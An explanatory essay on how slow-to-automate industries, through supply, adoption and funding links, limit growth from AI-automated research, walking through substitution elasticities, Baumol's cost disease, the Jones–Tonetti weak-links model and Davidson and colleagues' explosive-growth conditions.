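# How slow-to-automate industries limit automated research and development

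## How a slow industry can hold back automated research

Automated research and development is research in which AI systems do the work that scientists and engineers do today, such as proposing ideas, designing products, planning experiments and interpreting results. Economists disagree about how fast an economy could grow if AI took over all of this work. Their answers range from slightly faster than now to growth that keeps speeding up, and much of the disagreement is about the industries around research. A laboratory buys equipment and power from other firms, relies on other firms to put its discoveries to use, and needs someone to pay for its work. Any of these can involve a slow industry, meaning one that AI and robots automate late or whose productivity rises slowly.

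Computer chips are a useful case because their design and manufacture now move at very different speeds. In March 2026 the start-up Verkor described an AI agent that takes a chip from a written specification to a layout file ready for a factory. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026), in *Design Conductor*, report that it turned 219 words of requirements into a complete processor in 12 hours, without human help. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent designs a complete RISC-V CPU from a 219-word spec sheet* compares this with the 18 to 36 months that a commercial chip usually takes. The comparison favours the agent, because its makers say the processor roughly matches an Intel Celeron from 2011. Harder designs soon followed. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) describes an 80-hour run that designed an accelerator, a chip specialised for running AI models. OpenAI's engineers, working with the company's own models,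 took nine months to get a chip named Jalapeño from first code to factory handover. In Tom's Hardware's *'This is how AI should be used'*, OpenAI's head of hardware said the norm had been 18 months to two years.

TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, told reporters in June 2026 that demand "has outstripped what we can supply" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). If an AI agent produced a better chip design every day, TSMC could manufacture the newest one and get more computing from the same amount of silicon. But the amount of silicon it can produce depends on buildings, machines and electricity, and a new factory takes years to build.

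### Three links between research and other industries

The chip case illustrates the supply link, which is the dependence of research on things it buys, such as chips, instruments, power and buildings. Thubron, in *TSMC CEO says it will be "a long time"*, reports that the shortage extends to TSMC's equipment suppliers, its power supply and the packaging of finished chips, and that slow environmental permits and a lack of workers are delaying its American plants. AI research is especially exposed because models run on chips and help to design the next ones, as Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* describes, and each new generation of chips has to be made in a factory.

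A discovery also adds nothing to output until some industry adopts it (the use link). Charles I. Jones (2026) gives the example of self-driving cars in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a talk at Stanford. Driverless vehicles finished a desert race held by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in 2005, and more than twenty years later people still do most of the driving. Jones adds that electricity and computers changed the economy over about 50 years. The use link is also important in Trammell and Korinek's review of growth models of a world in which machines can do essentially all work. The review concludes that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, while automating research alone might not.

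Slow industries can also limit funding for research, because society pays for research out of total output. The largest cloud companies are on course to spend roughly 725 billion dollars on AI infrastructure in 2026, partly to serve customers and partly for research, according to TheStreet's *TSMC CEO sends blunt message to memory chip rivals* (2026). If a country devotes a constant share of output to research, and slow industries keep output growing at 2 percent a year, the research budget also grows at 2 percent, however capable AI scientists become. The link between output and funding can also help research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) bases its case partly on a loop in which higher output finances more research, which raises output again.

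### The elasticity of substitution

How much a shortage hurts depends on how easily something else can replace the scarce input. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma): the percentage by which producers change the ratio of two inputs when the inputs' relative price changes by one percent. A data centre can replace power from one plant with power from another almost perfectly, so σ is very high. A hospital short of anaesthetists gains little from more scalpels, so σ between the two is close to zero.

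If the elasticity of substitution between two inputs is above one, enough of the plentiful input can make up for any lack of the scarce one. Below one, the inputs are complements, and the scarcer input increasingly limits output because more of the other cannot make up for it. A bottleneck is an input so hard to replace that its scarcity limits output no matter how plentiful everything else becomes. Charles Jones calls an essential task a "weak link" when its slow progress holds back the whole in this way.

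The usual way to put this into an equation is the constant-elasticity production function, so called because σ stays the same at every level of output. Let X be the output of the tasks that AI makes abundant, Z the output of all other tasks, and a and b their weights in production. Total output Y is then

$$Y=\left(aX^{p}+bZ^{p}\right)^{1/p},\qquad p=\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}.$$

The function raises each input to a power p, takes a weighted sum of the results, and raises that sum to the power 1/p. When σ is below one, p is negative, so a very large X contributes a very small term to the sum. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply this function to a continuous range of tasks and derive a formula that comes up throughout the debate.

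Suppose X becomes infinite and nothing else changes. In competitive markets the tasks in X earn a share s of all income, equal to aX^p divided by Y^p. The other tasks earn the rest, so bZ^p equals (1 − s)Y^p. Now let X grow without limit. Because p is negative, aX^p shrinks to zero, and only the second term remains. The new level of output, raised to the power p, is therefore (1 − s) times the old level raised to the same power. Undoing the power gives

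$$\frac{Y_{\text{new}}}{Y_{\text{old}}}=\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}.$$

If the elasticity of substitution between software and other goods (σ) is below one, even an infinite supply of software would raise output by only a finite amount. Software accounts for about 2 percent of American GDP, so at σ = 0.5 an infinite supply would make the country about 2 percent richer.

People often quote a simpler version, 1/(1 − s), which comes from Amdahl's law, a 1967 result about parallel computing. *AI's most important number has never been measured* restates the law for office work: if a fraction f of a job cannot go any faster, speeding up everything else without limit makes the whole job at most 1/f times faster. With f = 1 − s, this is the formula above at σ = 0.5, where the exponent equals one. The two match because at σ = 0.5, p is −1 and output becomes 1/(a/X + b/Z),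 which is the speed of a job with two steps done one after the other, taking times a/X and b/Z. Many production processes allow much more or much less swapping between inputs, and for those 1/(1 − s) is the wrong number.

The condition that nothing else changes matters as well. When some tasks become free, the people and machines that used to perform them can move to the tasks that remain. If they are equally good at both, Z rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s), and the exponent in the formula goes up from σ/(1 − σ) to 1/(1 − σ). (Amdahl's figure then turns up again at σ = 0, where inputs combine only in fixed proportions.) For tasks that earn 30 percent of income, the results are:

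| σ | Output multiplies by, if nothing else changes | Output multiplies by, if freed workers and machines move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.09 | 1.56 |
| 0.5 | 1.43 | 2.04 |
| 0.8 | 4.2 | 5.9 |

The same technical achievement can therefore be worth 9 percent of output or several times the whole economy, depending on σ, which nobody observes directly. Estimates of σ matter a great deal, and so does whether σ for a modern laboratory is similar to σ for the economy as a whole.

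### Baumol's cost disease

Growth in X also changes prices. When σ is below one, the price of X falls faster than its quantity rises, so its share of income shrinks and spending moves towards whatever is still scarce. In the 1960s the economist William Baumol described why industries with slow productivity growth become relatively expensive, an effect known as Baumol's cost disease. A string quartet needs as many players and minutes as it did in Mozart's day, while a factory worker produces many times more. The quartet still has to pay enough to keep its players from leaving for better-paid work, so concerts become expensive relative to manufactured goods. The growth rate of the whole economy is an average of the growth rates of its parts, weighted by their shares of income. As the fast-growing parts get cheaper, their shares shrink and the average moves towards the growth rates of the slow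 ones.

Computers seem to fit the pattern. Charles Jones's essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) notes that desktop computer users now have 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but are not 100 million times more productive. Jones and Tonetti show that computers' share of American business income rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even as computing power grew enormously. This is what one would expect if σ is below one. A small income share can therefore be a sign of past progress, so s is a poor guide to how much an industry has contributed over time.

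The same thing can happen inside a laboratory. If AI scientists cost almost nothing, nearly the whole research budget goes to instruments, chips, power and test subjects, and the pace of research depends on how fast those improve.

### The idea production function

The calculation with s concerns a single jump in output. Lasting growth in income per person requires a continuing supply of new ideas, and economists describe that supply with an idea production function, an equation that gives the rate of new ideas from research effort and the stock of existing ideas. A common form, which *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) applies to software, is

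$$\frac{dA}{dt}=A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}.$$

Here A is the level of technology and E is research effort. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplication. If it is below one, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the flow of ideas, for instance because some of them chase the same result. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, E^λ divided by A^β. If β is above zero, research has diminishing returns, meaning that a constant research effort produces slower and slower growth as technology advances.

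The standard evidence for diminishing returns to research is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles I. Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip at the usual pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Jones and Tonetti take their parameters, λ = 1 and β = 3, from that work. With those values, each doubling of A cuts the growth that a given research effort produces to an eighth of its previous level.

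The returns to research, r, are the ratio of the two exponents, λ/β. They measure the percentage rise in the level of technology that eventually follows a one percent rise in research effort. With λ = 1 and β = 3, r is one third, so if research effort grows at a steady 3 percent a year, technology eventually grows at 1 percent a year. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that the returns to software research may exceed one, but that the evidence is inconclusive.

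### One-off gains, faster growth and explosive growth

A claim that AI will "boost growth" can refer to a one-off rise in output, faster steady growth, or explosive growth. In a one-off rise, output jumps and then grows at the old rate, as it would if infinite software made a country 2 percent richer. With faster steady growth, the growth rate rises and then stays constant, so output moves further and further above its old path. With explosive growth, the rate keeps rising, and in the models output would become infinite at a finite date.

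Clancy's *What if we could automate invention?* illustrates this with simple numbers, based on a 2019 model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin F. Jones and Charles I. Jones. Each step of technological progress takes twice as many inventor-years as the last. If all inventors are human and their number doubles every century, technology advances one step per century. Suppose instead that machines take over 2.3 percent of the remaining research tasks each year, and that every task is still essential. The people they replace move to the remaining tasks, which, together with population growth of 0.7 percent a year, increases the labour on each of those tasks by 3 percent a year. That labour doubles in about 23 years, so each step takes about 23 years, whether machines do 1 percent of the tasks or 99 percent. Growth is more than four times faster than with human inventors alone, but it does not accelerate.

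Full automation changes the result, because the economy can build more inventors as it grows. In Clancy's example, each step lets the economy build ten times as many machines but makes the next step twice as hard, so each step takes a fifth as long as the one before: 100 years, then 20, then 4, then less than one. An infinite number of steps would take 125 years in total. Nobody expects infinitely many steps to happen in reality, and Clancy points out that the speed of light alone would get in the way.

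*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) uses a looser definition, counting growth as explosive when it is about ten times faster than today's. An economy that settles at 40 percent growth a year would meet this definition but not the stricter one, because its growth rate would have stopped rising.

The idea production function shows when growth accelerates. Suppose AI does all the research and effort E rises in proportion to technology A, as it might if better software meant more or better AI researchers on the same computers. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ − β), so it rises with A if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r is greater than one. In that case, technology becomes infinite after 1/((λ − β)g) years, where g is the initial growth rate. With λ − β = 0.5 and g = 10 percent a year, that is 20 years.

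A slow industry weakens the assumption that effort keeps pace with technology. Suppose research combines AI scientists, whose number rises in proportion to A, with instruments and power in fixed supply, and σ between the two is below one. A one percent rise in A then raises effort by only s percent, where s is the fraction of research costs that goes to AI scientists. Growth accelerates only if r times s exceeds one, so with r = 2 it stops accelerating once s falls below one half. Because of Baumol's cost disease, s keeps falling as AI scientists become more plentiful, so no finite r sustains an explosion in this setup. To sustain one, the supply of instruments and power must also grow fast enough, or researchers must find methods that need less of them.

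## The case that the slowest tasks set the pace

The modern version of this argument comes from *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a chapter by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin F. Jones and Charles I. Jones that circulated in 2017 and was published in 2019. Its central claim is that whatever is essential and hard to improve limits growth, however good an economy becomes at everything else. The chapter applies this to producing ideas as well as goods. A laboratory with unlimited free data analysis still has to wait for its experiments, just as a car plant with unlimited free engines has to wait for tyres.

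In their model, machines take over one task after another, at a speed the economists assume rather than explain. Each takeover spreads the existing machines over more tasks and concentrates the workforce on fewer. This mechanism explains Clancy's example, in which steady automation made inventors faster without making them accelerate. Growth can become explosive if AI takes over every task in producing both goods and ideas. Until then, the tasks left to people can keep holding growth back.

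American history gives the argument some support. Income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1870, while electric light, the combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet arrived. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones's observation that many of these inventions also automated part of research, for instance by giving scientists better tools, yet the long-run growth rate apparently stayed the same. Jones also points out that growth might have slowed without them, in which case each one mattered a great deal.

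Charles Jones explains this with weak links, an idea that goes back to the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" theory. The name refers to the rubber seals whose failure in the cold destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. A firm that makes 17 of its 20 links infinitely strong may gain only modestly, because the other three still limit what it can do. In research, Jones says, a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but people still have to choose the matrix and the hypothesis to test.

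### A model of tasks, machines and people

Charles Jones and Tonetti turned this reasoning into a model that they could fit to American data. Total output combines a continuous range of tasks, with an elasticity of substitution σ below one between them. If every task but one had infinite output, total output would equal the output of that one task. Within each task, however, people and machines can replace each other completely:

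$$Y_i=\psi_{K,i}K_i+\psi_{L,i}L_i .$$

Here K_i and L_i are the machines and labour that firms assign to task i, and the two ψ terms measure how much of the task one machine or one worker gets done. Because the two terms are added, machines and labour are perfect substitutes within a task. Either a robot or a welder can weld a car door, so the factory uses whichever is cheaper. The factory cannot substitute one task for another in this way, because extra welding cannot make up for missing paint.

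A firm that pays a wage w and a machine rental r compares the cost of doing one unit of the task by hand, w/ψ_L, with the cost of doing it by machine, r/ψ_K. It automates the task when the machine becomes cheaper. Better machines and higher wages both make this happen sooner. The model therefore explains the timing of automation, which the 2019 chapter took as given.

The model keeps the list of tasks fixed and treats each invention as a new way of doing an existing task. Farmers, for example, have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. The fixed list is partly for convenience. If all tasks are essential, adding a new one could easily lower output, which is an odd way to represent invention.

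### Why switching to a machine brings no gain by itself

Suppose a person can do a task for 100 dollars. While a machine costs 101 dollars, the firm keeps the person. When the machine's cost falls to 100 dollars, the firm can switch, but it saves nothing at first. If the machine then improves 3.6 percent a year faster than people do, after twenty years it does the task for about half of what a person would cost.

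The same reasoning holds for the whole economy, as long as machine costs fall gradually. Economists usually measure technology with total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of capital and labour combined. In the Jones–Tonetti model its growth rate is

$$g_{TFP}=g_Z+g_L+s_K\,(g_K-g_L).$$

The terms g_K and g_L are the rates at which machines and people get better at the tasks they already do, s_K is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and g_Z covers everything else, such as better products. In this equation, automating a task raises growth only because the task then improves at the faster rate g_K instead of g_L.

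Weak links affect growth through the capital share s_K. If machines kept improving at a fixed set of tasks, those tasks would become cheap and their share of income would shrink, as in Baumol's cost disease, until further improvement hardly mattered. Automating new tasks pushes the share back up. Growth therefore needs both machines that keep improving and a steady supply of new tasks for them to do.

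This equation assumes gradual change, so it leaves out the immediate gain a firm would make if an AI system suddenly became able to do a task at a tenth of the human cost.

### Measuring automation since 1950

To use the equation, Jones and Tonetti needed to know what share of tasks machines performed in each decade. There are no official statistics on this, so they used Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that searches for sources and writes reports. For each industry, they asked for a long list of essential tasks that people could in principle do. For car-making, they asked for 100 tasks that existed in 1950 as well as today, such as attaching tyres and installing windscreens. They then used ChatGPT to estimate how far machines had taken over each task in one year of every decade. The average across the list was the industry's automated share.

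Across American private business, this share rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. The part left to people shrank from 67 to 19 percent, or by about 1.7 percent a year.

The rest can be calculated from official data. Labour productivity, adjusted for changes in labour's share of income, grew by 2.3 percent a year. Some of that growth came from concentrating workers on fewer tasks. In the model, this effect equals the automation rate divided by 1 − σ. With σ = 0.3, it is 1.7/0.7, or about 2.4 percent a year, slightly more than the total growth. So people's own improvement and all other sources of progress together contributed about −0.1 percent a year. But TFP grew by 1.2 percent a year, so improvements in machines must account for the difference. Since capital earned only 35 percent of income, machines must have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

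That figure is a lower bound, and it depends on the assumption that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first. The two economists defend this assumption with the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that tasks people find hard, such as complex mathematics, tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa. In the five industries they studied separately, the lower bound ranges from 3.2 points in farming to 9.5 in computers.

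The official data already subtract the effect of more schooling, which makes it less surprising that people have improved so little. The two economists suggest imagining a graduate of today and one of 1950 who both have to invert a matrix without a computer. Today's graduate would probably not do much better.

They then asked what would have happened if businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950 while machines kept improving at the jobs they already had. By 2023 the capital share would have fallen almost to zero, compared with 42 percent in reality, and at least 87 percent of the TFP growth since 1950 would have disappeared. Better machines would have added little to productivity without new tasks to apply them to. The researchers assume that inventors would have improved machines just as quickly with fewer uses for them, but concede that this need not be true.

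These results depend on σ, but they depend even more on ChatGPT's judgement. For private business, the robustness checks give:

| Assumption | Machines' lead over people, at least (points a year) | TFP growth lost if automation had stopped in 1950, at least |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1 | 2.2 | 57% |
| σ = 0.3 (baseline) | 3.6 | 87% |
| σ = 0.5 | 6.2 | 134% |
| σ = 0.3, automation half as fast | 0.1 | not reported |

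(A loss above 100 percent means that productivity would have fallen.) The conclusion holds for different values of σ. But halving the automation rate nearly eliminates the lower bound on machines' lead, so the claim that machines improve at least 3 points a year faster depends on the accuracy of ChatGPT's history of automation. That history may overstate the pace of automation, because the lists cannot include tasks that did not exist in 1950, and people still do many of these newer tasks, such as repairing computers.

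In their January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results, and in March they planned to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary. Their estimates have changed. The January draft put machines' lead at 5 points or more and attributed essentially all TFP growth since 1950 to automation. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a seminar the two economists gave in February, put automation's share of past growth at around half.

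### What infinite software would add

The 2 percent gain from infinite software, described in the previous section, assumes that σ is 0.5. At the value of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer, the gain is less than 1 percent, and even at 0.75 it is only about 6 percent.

The same calculation for all cognitive work, which they take to be half of labour's income and so a third of GDP, gives a gain of about 18 percent. According to Conversable Economist, Charles Jones calculates in the published essay that replacing all cognitive labour would raise GDP by 19 percent, but he now takes that labour to be 50 percent of the economy's inputs. The formula gives 19 percent with σ = 0.2, so the published essay assumes a larger share for cognitive labour and more difficult substitution than the earlier calculation.

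The calculation understates these gains for two reasons. First, it leaves everyone who used to do cognitive work idle. If they moved to manual jobs and doubled the labour there, the same production function with σ = 0.3 would give a gain of nearly 50 percent. Second, it holds technology fixed, so infinite software can't help anyone design a better robot or a new drug. The software example is a good argument against the idea that infinite amounts of one product mean infinite wealth, but it has no bearing on what automated research could do, because that requires a model in which ideas feed back into production.

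### Research made from the same tasks as goods

The full model of Jones and Tonetti includes that feedback. New ideas come from the equation

$$\frac{dQ}{dt}=q\,R^{\lambda}Q^{\phi},\qquad C+I+R=Y,$$

where Q is the stock of ideas, q is a constant, and R is the part of total output Y that goes to research. The rest goes to consumption C and investment I. This is the idea production function of the previous section in different notation, with λ = 1 and φ = −2, so the returns to research r are again one third.

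R consists of ordinary output. Economists call this a "lab equipment" model because research uses the same all-purpose good that households consume and firms invest. Producing that good involves every task in the economy, in the usual proportions. If caring for dementia patients or running a kindergarten is slow to automate, that slows the production of ideas exactly as much as the production of goods. The model assumes that research cannot avoid slow tasks. The two economists' data don't test whether real laboratories could get by with fewer slow tasks than the economy at large. Benjamin Jones's model of research addresses that question directly.

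The lab-equipment assumption may overstate or understate how much slow tasks limit research. A group developing AI software needs chips and power but little slow-to-automate work such as kindergarten teaching, so it may be less exposed to slow tasks than the average business. A drug developer that has to wait for patients to respond to treatment may be more exposed. The assumption is useful because it includes both the supply link and the funding link, since a slow task reduces both what research can buy and the output that pays for it.

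### Two simulated futures

New ideas make both machines and people more productive, but machines benefit much more. If the pattern of American business since 1950 continues, a 1 percent larger stock of ideas makes machines about 4 percent more productive and people 0.5 percent more productive. Better machines take over more tasks, the economy grows, and more output goes into research. Jones and Tonetti call this loop a flywheel.

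Growth accelerates slowly at first. Income per person goes from growing 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. In 2060, incomes are 13 percent higher than they would have been with constant growth, compared with 19 percent in the January draft. Charles Jones's slides of May 2026 show slightly faster growth, with rates of 2.3, 2.6 and 3.0 percent where the March draft had 2.2, 2.5 and 2.9.

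The second simulation gives every industry the automation record of the computer industry, where machines improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Charles Jones calls it "Moore's Law everywhere", after the regular doubling of transistors on a chip. Growth starts at 4.2 percent a year, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless people must always perform some essential tasks. Because the simulation starts in 2020 with growth already at twice its historical average, that date is best read as about forty years after the whole economy begins to automate like the computer industry.

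A single number, Φ (phi), determines whether growth explodes in the baseline version of each simulation, in which the share of tasks that people do shrinks towards zero but never reaches it:

$$\Phi=r\left(\theta_L+\frac{s}{1-s}\,\theta_K\right).$$

The two θ terms are the percentages by which people and machines improve when the stock of ideas grows by 1 percent, and s is capital's long-run share of income, about 36 percent. Dividing by 1 − s accounts for output that firms reinvest in more machines. Growth is explosive if Φ is above one and settles at a constant rate of nΦ/(1 − Φ) if Φ is below one, where n is the population growth rate.

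For the computer simulation Φ is 2.06. One might expect growth to explode quickly with a value that high, but in the simulation it takes about 40 years. Jones and Tonetti attribute the slowness to weak links, which dampen growth until machines have taken over nearly all the remaining tasks. (A rough approximation that uses only Φ and the initial growth rate gives 23 years.)

If past trends continue, Φ is 0.95. With population growing at 1 percent a year, economic growth eventually reaches 19 percent a year, but takes far longer than a century to get there. The claim that growth stays finite is uncertain, because a long-run capital share of 38 percent instead of 36 would put Φ above the threshold of one, and the paper's own formula gives a share of 41 percent with the parameter values listed in the March draft. The claim that growth accelerates slowly is much more reliable, because the paths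 for the next 75 years look the same whatever happens afterwards.

Long-run growth depends mostly on the last few tasks. If people must always perform 3 percent of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people themselves improve. If machines can take over every task within a finite time, growth explodes even in the slower simulation, though not this century. History offers little guidance on which of these is right, so the two economists show all three possibilities. In this model, even a small share of tasks left to people tightly limits output. If people kept 5 percent of tasks and machines did the rest infinitely well, output would rise to about 3.6 times its current level at σ = 0.3, and would then grow only as fast as people improved at the remaining tasks.

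### Objections to the speed of automation

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts largely to weak links, and the Jones–Tonetti paper is a leading example. The model's results depend heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, and there is respectable evidence that it is low. Jones and Tonetti rely on a review of many studies that puts the elasticity between capital and labour at about 0.3, and on recent papers that find 0.4 to 0.7. They argue that σ must be lower than these estimates because firms that automate are already replacing labour with capital. However, most of the evidence comes from ordinary production, and σ could be quite different in a research laboratory.

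Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post about a later draft with σ = 0.2, argues that the model automates tasks too slowly. It predicts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the paper's fastest scenario. Its main objection is that the model projects a century of narrow automation into an age of general-purpose AI. The paper's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from systems whose learning carries over from one task to another. The post cites measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, which show AI completing longer and longer tasks. It also predicts that robots will match a typical worker at general labour around 2030. On this view, software no longer limits robots much, and the remaining work is mostly ordinary hardware engineering.

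Bayesian Investor accepts the model and believes that faster automation would produce the higher forecast within it, so the disagreement is mostly about how fast machines will take over the remaining tasks, especially physical ones. On this point, Bayesian Investor is more confident than the evidence warrants. METR's measurements concern work at a computer, and the post asserts that the pattern extends to physical work, citing two papers on robot dexterity. But Bayesian Investor is right that a trend fitted to past automation, such as combine harvesters and spreadsheets, may be a poor guide to machines that can learn most jobs.

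The paper contains a partial answer. Its computer-industry simulation represents the case in which AI breaks with the past, and Jones and Tonetti say the real future probably lies between their two simulations, which they describe as extremes. However, the fast simulation is less extreme than it sounds. Machines initially take over about 4 percent of the remaining tasks each year, and at that rate people would still do half of them after 17 years. The rate rises over time, but an economy in which robots can do most human work by 2030 is well outside the range that Jones and Tonetti simulated.

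Charles Jones argues that a change can be just as large in the end if it takes 30 years instead of 5. He expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

Bayesian Investor also expects weak links to remain after capable robots arrive, but as limits on energy and similar inputs, and concludes that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. That does not follow, because if nothing can easily replace electricity, a shortage of it limits output in the same way as a shortage of electricians. The Jones–Tonetti model has no such shortages, because new ideas improve machines by the same percentage at every task, and the only slow tasks are those that people perform. It also leaves out land and natural resources, which, as Conversable Economist notes, AI cannot create. If power stations and chip factories improve more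 slowly than other machines, growth would accelerate less than in the paper's full-automation scenario, even with no workers left in production.

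## The case that research fields can speed one another up

Charles Jones and Tonetti's model has a single stock of ideas, and a one percent rise in research effort eventually raises it by only a third of a percent. That figure describes the American economy as a whole. Chips and AI software have improved far more relative to the research effort, and each helps the other improve, because better chips allow larger experiments and better software gets more out of every chip. Davidson and colleagues (2026) model such fields separately and find that growth can become explosive once AI does enough of the research, even if people still do all the work of producing goods and services.

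The paper tests a claim that many AI researchers make. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025), an early set of slides on the model, quotes it from Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner accepted that robotics might take longer to automate and that medicine and law might adopt AI slowly, but argued that automating AI research would be enough, because the automated researchers would then solve whatever problems remained. The slides end with a historical puzzle for this argument. Automating farming did not make growth explode, even though tractors produced more food, which fed more people, some of whom designed better tractors. One answer is diminishing returns, since a loop of this kind speeds up only if each round adds more to the next than the last one did.

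Economists had already studied how research in one field contributes to research in another. In 2011 Rachel Ngai and Roberto Samaniego built a growth model in which industries differ in how readily research produces results. They attributed most of the long-run variation in productivity growth across industries to this difference. Ernest Liu and Song Ma used patent citations to map which fields draw on which (an "innovation network") and worked out how a society should divide its research money among the fields. Davidson and colleagues add AI to such a network as something that some fields improve and all can use.

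### Two fields that help each other

Their simplest example has two technologies, AI software and computer hardware. Let S be the quality of the software and H the quality of the chips. Leaving out constants, their growth rates are

$$g_S=S^{-a_S}H^{b_S},\qquad g_H=H^{-a_H}S^{b_H}.$$

The two a's measure each field's diminishing returns, and the two b's measure spillovers, meaning how much progress in one field speeds up the other. Growth explodes if the product of the spillovers is greater than the product of the diminishing returns:

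$$b_S\,b_H>a_S\,a_H.$$

Suppose software has steep diminishing returns (a = 2) and hardware has mild ones (a = 0.5), with spillovers of 1.5 into software and 1 into hardware. A 1 percent improvement in software slows further software progress by 2 percent, which a 1.33 percent improvement in hardware exactly offsets. That hardware improvement slows further hardware progress by 0.67 percent, but the software improvement speeds it up by 1 percent. Software progress therefore keeps its pace while hardware progress gets faster, so the next round starts faster. If the spillover into hardware were only 0.5, the software improvement would speed up hardware progress by only 0.5 percent, less than the 0.67 percent slowdown, and both fields would gradually slow down.

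In this example, either field would slow down on its own. A field where ideas run out quickly can keep going if it gets enough help from one where ideas run out slowly.

In the model, the spillovers come from AI labour, which equals the quality of the software multiplied by the number of chips and by the quality of each chip. If AI does a share f_S of the tasks in software research, a 1 percent increase in AI labour raises the flow of software ideas by λ_S f_S percent, where λ is the exponent on effort in the idea production function. Better chips help software research by this amount. Better software helps software research by the same amount, so its diminishing returns shrink from β_S to β_S − λ_S f_S. Hardware research follows the same pattern. When these expressions go into the product rule, most of the terms cancel, and what remains is

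$$r_S f_S+r_H f_H>1,$$

where r is λ/β, the returns to research in each field. With the paper's values of 1 for software and 5 for hardware, automating half of software research and 12 percent of hardware research gives 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, which is enough for an explosion. Neither would be enough without the other.

### Adding output and the money for chips

The full model adds two more uses of AI, which does a share f_Y of the tasks in producing goods and services and a share f_A of the tasks in general research. General research covers everything from drugs to new materials and raises total factor productivity. The economy spends a fixed share of its output on chips, so the funding link supports growth when higher output leads to more chips and therefore more AI labour. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a 2026 column on their paper, Davidson and colleagues report that the world's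 stock of AI computing power had doubled every seven months since 2022.

The condition for explosive growth is

$$f_Y+1\cdot f_S+5f_H+0.53f_A>1.$$

A 1 percent increase in AI labour illustrates how the four weights work. The increase improves software by f_S percent and chips by 5f_H percent, as in the two-field example. It also raises total labour in production by f_Y percent. Because labour earns 60 percent of income, output first rises by 0.6f_Y percent. Firms then reinvest some of the extra output in machines, which eventually brings the gain to f_Y percent. General research raises productivity by 0.32f_A percent, which the same reinvestment turns into an output gain of 0.32f_A/0.6, or about 0.53f_A, percent. Chip purchases rise in proportion to output. All four effects therefore add to AI labour, and if together they add more than the initial 1 percent, each round of increases is larger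 than the one before.

| Share of tasks AI does | Left side of the condition | Time to infinite output in the paper's simulations |
|---|---|---|
| All general research, nothing else | 0.53 | no explosion |
| All software research, nothing else | 1.00 | exactly at the threshold |
| 20% of hardware research, nothing else | 1.00 | exactly at the threshold |
| 13% of everything | 1.00 (rounded) | at the threshold |
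| 15% of everything | 1.13 | 16 years |
| All software research, 5% of everything else | 1.33 | about 6 years |
| 20% of everything | 1.51 | 9 years |
| All software and general research, nothing else | 1.53 | not reported |

Most people would find 13 percent surprisingly low. Two thirds of it comes from hardware, whose weight of 5 is larger than the other three weights combined. According to the column, a hardware research task matters about ten times as much as a task in producing final goods. But in the paper's weights, hardware counts five times as much as final goods and about ten times as much as general research.

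### An explosion with no automation in production

The last row of the table matters most for the question of slow industries. In that row, AI does all the software research and general research, while people do all the production and chip design. The sum is 1 + 0.53 = 1.53, so growth explodes even though no factory, hospital or building site has automated anything.

In software research, 1 percent more AI labour makes software 1 percent better, which is equivalent to 1 percent more AI labour. General research also makes the whole economy more productive, and the richer economy buys more chips. With those extra chips, a 1 percent increase in AI labour leads to a further increase of more than 1 percent.

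But general research helps the AI researchers only through those chips. If chip factories couldn't expand, the economy would get richer without getting more computing power, the 0.53 would drop out, and the sum would fall back to 1. The explosion therefore depends on human workers supplying chips, and the buildings and power stations needed for them, as fast as output grows. People who worry about slow industries doubt that workers can do this.

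In the model, the supply link holds because general technology multiplies all output equally. A new idea makes a builder, a nurse and a chip engineer more productive by the same percentage as soon as someone has it. By contrast, in Charles Jones and Tonetti's main projection, human workers gain only about an eighth as much from new ideas as machines do. The model also has no use link, because no industry is slow to adopt new ideas. It therefore shows that unautomated production need not stop an explosion if research still makes that production more efficient. It doesn't establish whether research does this for the slowest industries.

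### Where the weights come from

The weight of 1 on production follows from the assumption that labour and capital together earn all income. If land and natural resources earned 10 percent of income, capital 35 percent and labour 55 percent, the weight would be 0.55/0.65, or about 0.85. The other three weights come from estimates of the returns to research, which are far less certain.

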